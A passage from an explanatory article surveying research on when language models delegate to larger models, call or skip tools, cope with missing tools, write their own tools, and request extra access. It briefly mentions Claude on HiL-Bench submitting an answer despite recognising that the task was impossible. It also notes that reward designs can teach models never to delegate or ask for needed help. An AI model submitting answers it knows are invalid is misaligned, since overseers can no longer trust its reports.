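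Roughly two thirds of the improvement came from treating competition problems as harder than school ones, and the rest from telling problems of the same type apart. When the researchers shuffled the trained Qwen3-4B's choices among problems from the same source, its score fell from 0.80 to about 0.70, still above the 0.51 before training.

Some of the skill carried over to programming. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained only on choosing whether to keep or delegate maths problems solved 67% of the programming problems it kept, and could solve only 15% of those it delegated.

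Delegation also improved the final answers. The trained Qwen3-4B passed 73 of the 490 maths problems to a 235-billion-parameter model, which raised overall accuracy from 69% to 80%. Accuracy would have been 72% if it had passed on 73 problems at random, and 86% if it had passed on all of them. Delegating 15% of the problems therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that delegating all of them would have given.

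But the large model may also fail on problems the small model can't solve. In a science test with models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the small model failed on 49.1% of questions. The large model could answer 29.9% of all questions where the small one failed, and both failed on the other 19.2%. Yang and colleagues therefore trained another version with a reward based on the request rule, which was the chosen model's success rate minus a penalty for each delegation. This version did better than the other practical methods they tried. When the penalty was high, however, the model learned never to delegate, partly because it again made the same choice in every rollout.

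### Who should choose the model?

A developer can also leave the decision to a *router*, a separate program that sends each question to one of several models. A router can learn from the past results of many models, and it isn't affected by a model's overconfidence in its own abilities.

Yang and colleagues compared their trained Qwen models with a simple rule based on OLMoE, a small model from another developer. OLMoE attempted each programming problem 32 times, and the rule delegated the problems OLMoE solved least often. The rule delegated the same number of problems as the Qwen models did, but its macro F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 lower. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter model's policy decided which maths problems the 1.7-billion-parameter model would delegate. The policy had the smaller model keep 89% of the problems, although it could solve only 78%.

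These results show that general difficulty is an imperfect guide to what a particular model can do. They don't show that models are better routers than outside programs, because the OLMoE rule used none of the Qwen models' own results. Xiao and colleagues' outside predictor learned from such results and was as accurate as the model itself.

Another option is to have the model answer five times and delegate when its answers disagree. For Qwen3-4B, this was nearly as good as the trained choice in maths (0.78 against 0.80) and clearly better in science (0.75 against 0.64). It is practical for short questions but probably too expensive for a long task such as investigating why customers left, because the model would have to complete the investigation five times before deciding whether to delegate it.

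In all these tests, the model hands over a self-contained question before starting work. An agent that needs help on the third day of an investigation also has to explain what it has tried and found. If it leaves out something important, the stronger model may repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Using a tool that is already there

Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do without one. A calculator adds little for a model that multiplies large numbers reliably, but a weaker model may need one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures need separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the model the tool and recorded whether it used it.

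Four small models got a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of all problems in each group:

| Model | Needed it and used it | Needed it but didn't use it | Used it without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% |

The smallest Llama model needed the calculator for just over half the problems, but used it on only a quarter of those. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite mistake, using the calculator when it didn't need to. But on 817 factual questions with a search tool, it more often failed to search when it needed to (17.9%) than searched unnecessarily (13.2%). The models don't seem to have one general bias for or against tools.

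Some of the "unnecessary" calls may have been sensible. A model with 95% accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting all ten answers right, in which case the study counts the calculator as unnecessary, even though using it would make the model more reliable. When a tool uses few resources, failing to call it when it's needed is usually a worse error than calling it when it isn't.

Cheng and colleagues also investigated whether the models failed to recognise that they needed a tool, or recognised it and didn't act. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed the tool. In most of the errors they found when tracing individual questions through two of the models, the classifier was right but the model did the opposite. The researchers call this a *knowing-doing gap*. It resembles Claude's behaviour on HiL-Bench when it recognised that a task was impossible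 and submitted an answer anyway.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word here. The researchers trained the classifier on the correct labels, so it could have learned that problems with long numbers are hard. The hidden states would contain a problem's length even if the model never used it to judge its own ability. The signal was also weaker for factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty.

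Software can use the signal to decide when a model calls a tool. When the researchers forced a tool call whenever the classifier predicted a need, and blocked the call otherwise, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On factual questions, they fell by about a third and just under a half, respectively.

### Internal signals or training?

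Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used hidden states in a similar way in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. Their method, MeCo, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model generates an answer about whether it needs a tool, starting with "yes" or "no", and a detector scores the hidden state behind that first word. The software then determines whether to call the tool by comparing the score with a threshold, which is different for "yes" and "no" answers.

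On Metatool, a benchmark about when to use tools, MeCo raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 58.3% to 74.0% when the model was given a short prompt. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples helped more, reaching 80.8% without MeCo and 82.3% with it. But Metatool uses the same answer key for every model, so a strong model can lose points for rightly answering from memory.

SMART relies on training instead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, were mainly concerned with *tool overuse*, which they define as

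$$O = \alpha\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of questions the model can answer without tools and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it uses a tool anyway. A model that can answer 80% of questions unaided, but uses a tool on half of them, has an overuse rate of 40%. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, the rate was above 50%.

Researchers built a set of more than 3,000 questions that mix steps a model can do alone with steps that need code, a web search or a question to the user. Each worked solution explains why a step does or doesn't need a tool. Models fine-tuned on these solutions used tools 24% less on average and gave better answers.

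Too many tool calls can make answers worse as well as slower. A small Mistral model correctly answered 19.6% of questions about obscure and recent facts without tools, but only 10.3% with them. After training that didn't cover these facts, its average number of calls fell from 6.46 to 0.99, and its accuracy rose to 25.8%.

Fewer calls aren't always better, though. On vague requests with two to four missing details, GPT-4o asked the user only 1.17 questions on average, while the trained models asked more than three. After training, one of the larger Mistral models used tools half as much in maths, but its accuracy fell from 76% to about 70%. A developer who rewarded only low tool use could end up with an agent that doesn't ask for help it needs.

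### When a tool is missing or broken

An agent's tools can stop working, or it may not have the right one. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested what models do in these cases in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 1,749 tasks and 906 working tools, such as services that report the weather. For some tasks they removed a detail from the request, and for others they took away a tool the model needed. They then repeated the test with a person the model could ask for help at any point.

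The table shows the share of tasks that two models from 2024 completed. With complete requests and all the tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 67% and GPT-4o 68%.

| What was missing | Claude alone | Claude with a person | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail in the request | 31% | 61% | 36% | 61% |
| A tool a person can easily replace | 41% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| A tool a person can't easily replace | 9% | 7% | 11% | 10% |

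A person can easily supply the name of a city but can't simulate a rocket launch, which explains why human help made no difference in the last row. It doesn't explain the middle row, where the missing tools did jobs that anyone could do, such as adding two small numbers or telling a joke. Claude asked the person for help in only 19% of these tasks and GPT-4o in only 15%, compared with about 60% when the request lacked a detail.

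Noticing that a tool was missing didn't reliably lead to a request for help. When a hard-to-replace tool was missing, Claude said in 85% of cases that it lacked the right tools or wasn't sure it had them, but it asked for help in only 27%. GPT-4o noticed far less often, yet completed about as many tasks.

The person in these tests could answer questions but couldn't repair a tool or provide a new one. An agent that asked the person to restore the flight-checking service would have made the right request and gained nothing. The results therefore show the limits of one kind of help, tested with models that are now two years old, and don't show that asking about a broken tool is useless.

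### Searching for tools

An agent with thousands of available tools can't read all their descriptions without filling its context. *MCP-Zero* (2025) therefore prompts the model to name the subject area and operation it needs if its own knowledge isn't enough for the task. Software then compares this description with an index of tools and returns the closest matches. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

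Explicitly allowing a model to say that it lacks something may help with the reluctance seen in FAIL-TaLMs, but it helps less when the model is overconfident.

Longer tasks need several searches. *ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for finding and combining tools, found no details of how the original MCP-Zero handled repeated requests, so its own version adds a model that splits a question into parts and searches for a tool for each. Splitting in advance works if the parts are predictable. But an agent investigating lost customers may not know it needs a translation tool until it opens the complaints and finds that half are in Portuguese.

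### Writing tools

If no suitable tool exists, an agent can sometimes write one. Wolfe's *Can language models make their own tools?* describes two early systems from 2023. In LaTM, GPT-4 wrote a Python function from a few worked examples, then wrote and ran tests for it. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, could use the function on later problems of the same kind. For each new problem, another model, the dispatcher, picked an existing tool or decided that a new one was needed, and it was right about 95% of the time. The other system, CREATOR, used error messages to revise tools that failed.

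Agents now routinely write tools, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played unfamiliar games. *CUAWright* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a workspace for saving programs while it carried out computer tasks from the OSWorld 2 benchmark. The agent saved 776 programs in total, with at least one in 85% of the tasks. In one task, it had to pick out medical records from the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that combined the images into a single picture so that it could read them all at once instead of opening them one by one.

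The agent ran only about a quarter of its programs more than once, so most were closer to single-use scripts than to lasting additions to its abilities. Some of the repeated runs may also have been retries after an error.

A tool that the agent keeps can spread a mistake to every task that uses it. A script for counting customers may work on March's file but silently skip half of April's because the date format changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, warns that adding tools without testing and documenting them can make an agent less reliable. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) recommends that benchmarks score an agent's tools separately from its success on the task, and retest old tools as the collection grows. Otherwise an agent could get full marks with a faulty tool because the fault didn't affect the task being scored.

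### Choosing from a menu or asking for something new

In most of these experiments, the agent chooses from a fixed set of options. A model that delegates a question picks one of two options that the researchers set up in advance, and the models with a calculator or a search tool have a similar choice. MCP-Zero comes closer to a real request because the agent describes what it needs without seeing a list of what is available, but it can get only what someone has already put in the index.

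An agent can gain an ability that nobody supplied by writing its own tool, without requesting anything. The tool is limited to the permissions the agent already has. A script that analyses billing records faster than a person still can't open records the agent isn't allowed to read.

The person in FAIL-TaLMs and the ask-the-user tool in SMART accept questions in the agent's own words, but they provide information or do a small piece of work rather than grant new access. None of the experiments tests whether an agent can make the kind of request a good employee makes, such as "I need read-only access to last year's billing records for two days, because the survey doesn't show who left after the price rise." To make this request, the agent must identify what is missing, choose the smallest permission that would supply it, explain why the work is worth the trouble, and send the request to someone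 who can approve it.

That person shouldn't approve it on the agent's estimate alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook on agents, treats safety and security risks as part of giving agents tools, since an agent with more access can do more damage. In the first example, help had a net benefit of 0.2. If the new access also brought a 1% chance of 50 units of damage, the expected damage would be 0.5, which exceeds that benefit, so the owner should refuse. An agent trained only to finish its task has no incentive to account for that damage, so the decision should be made by someone who does.
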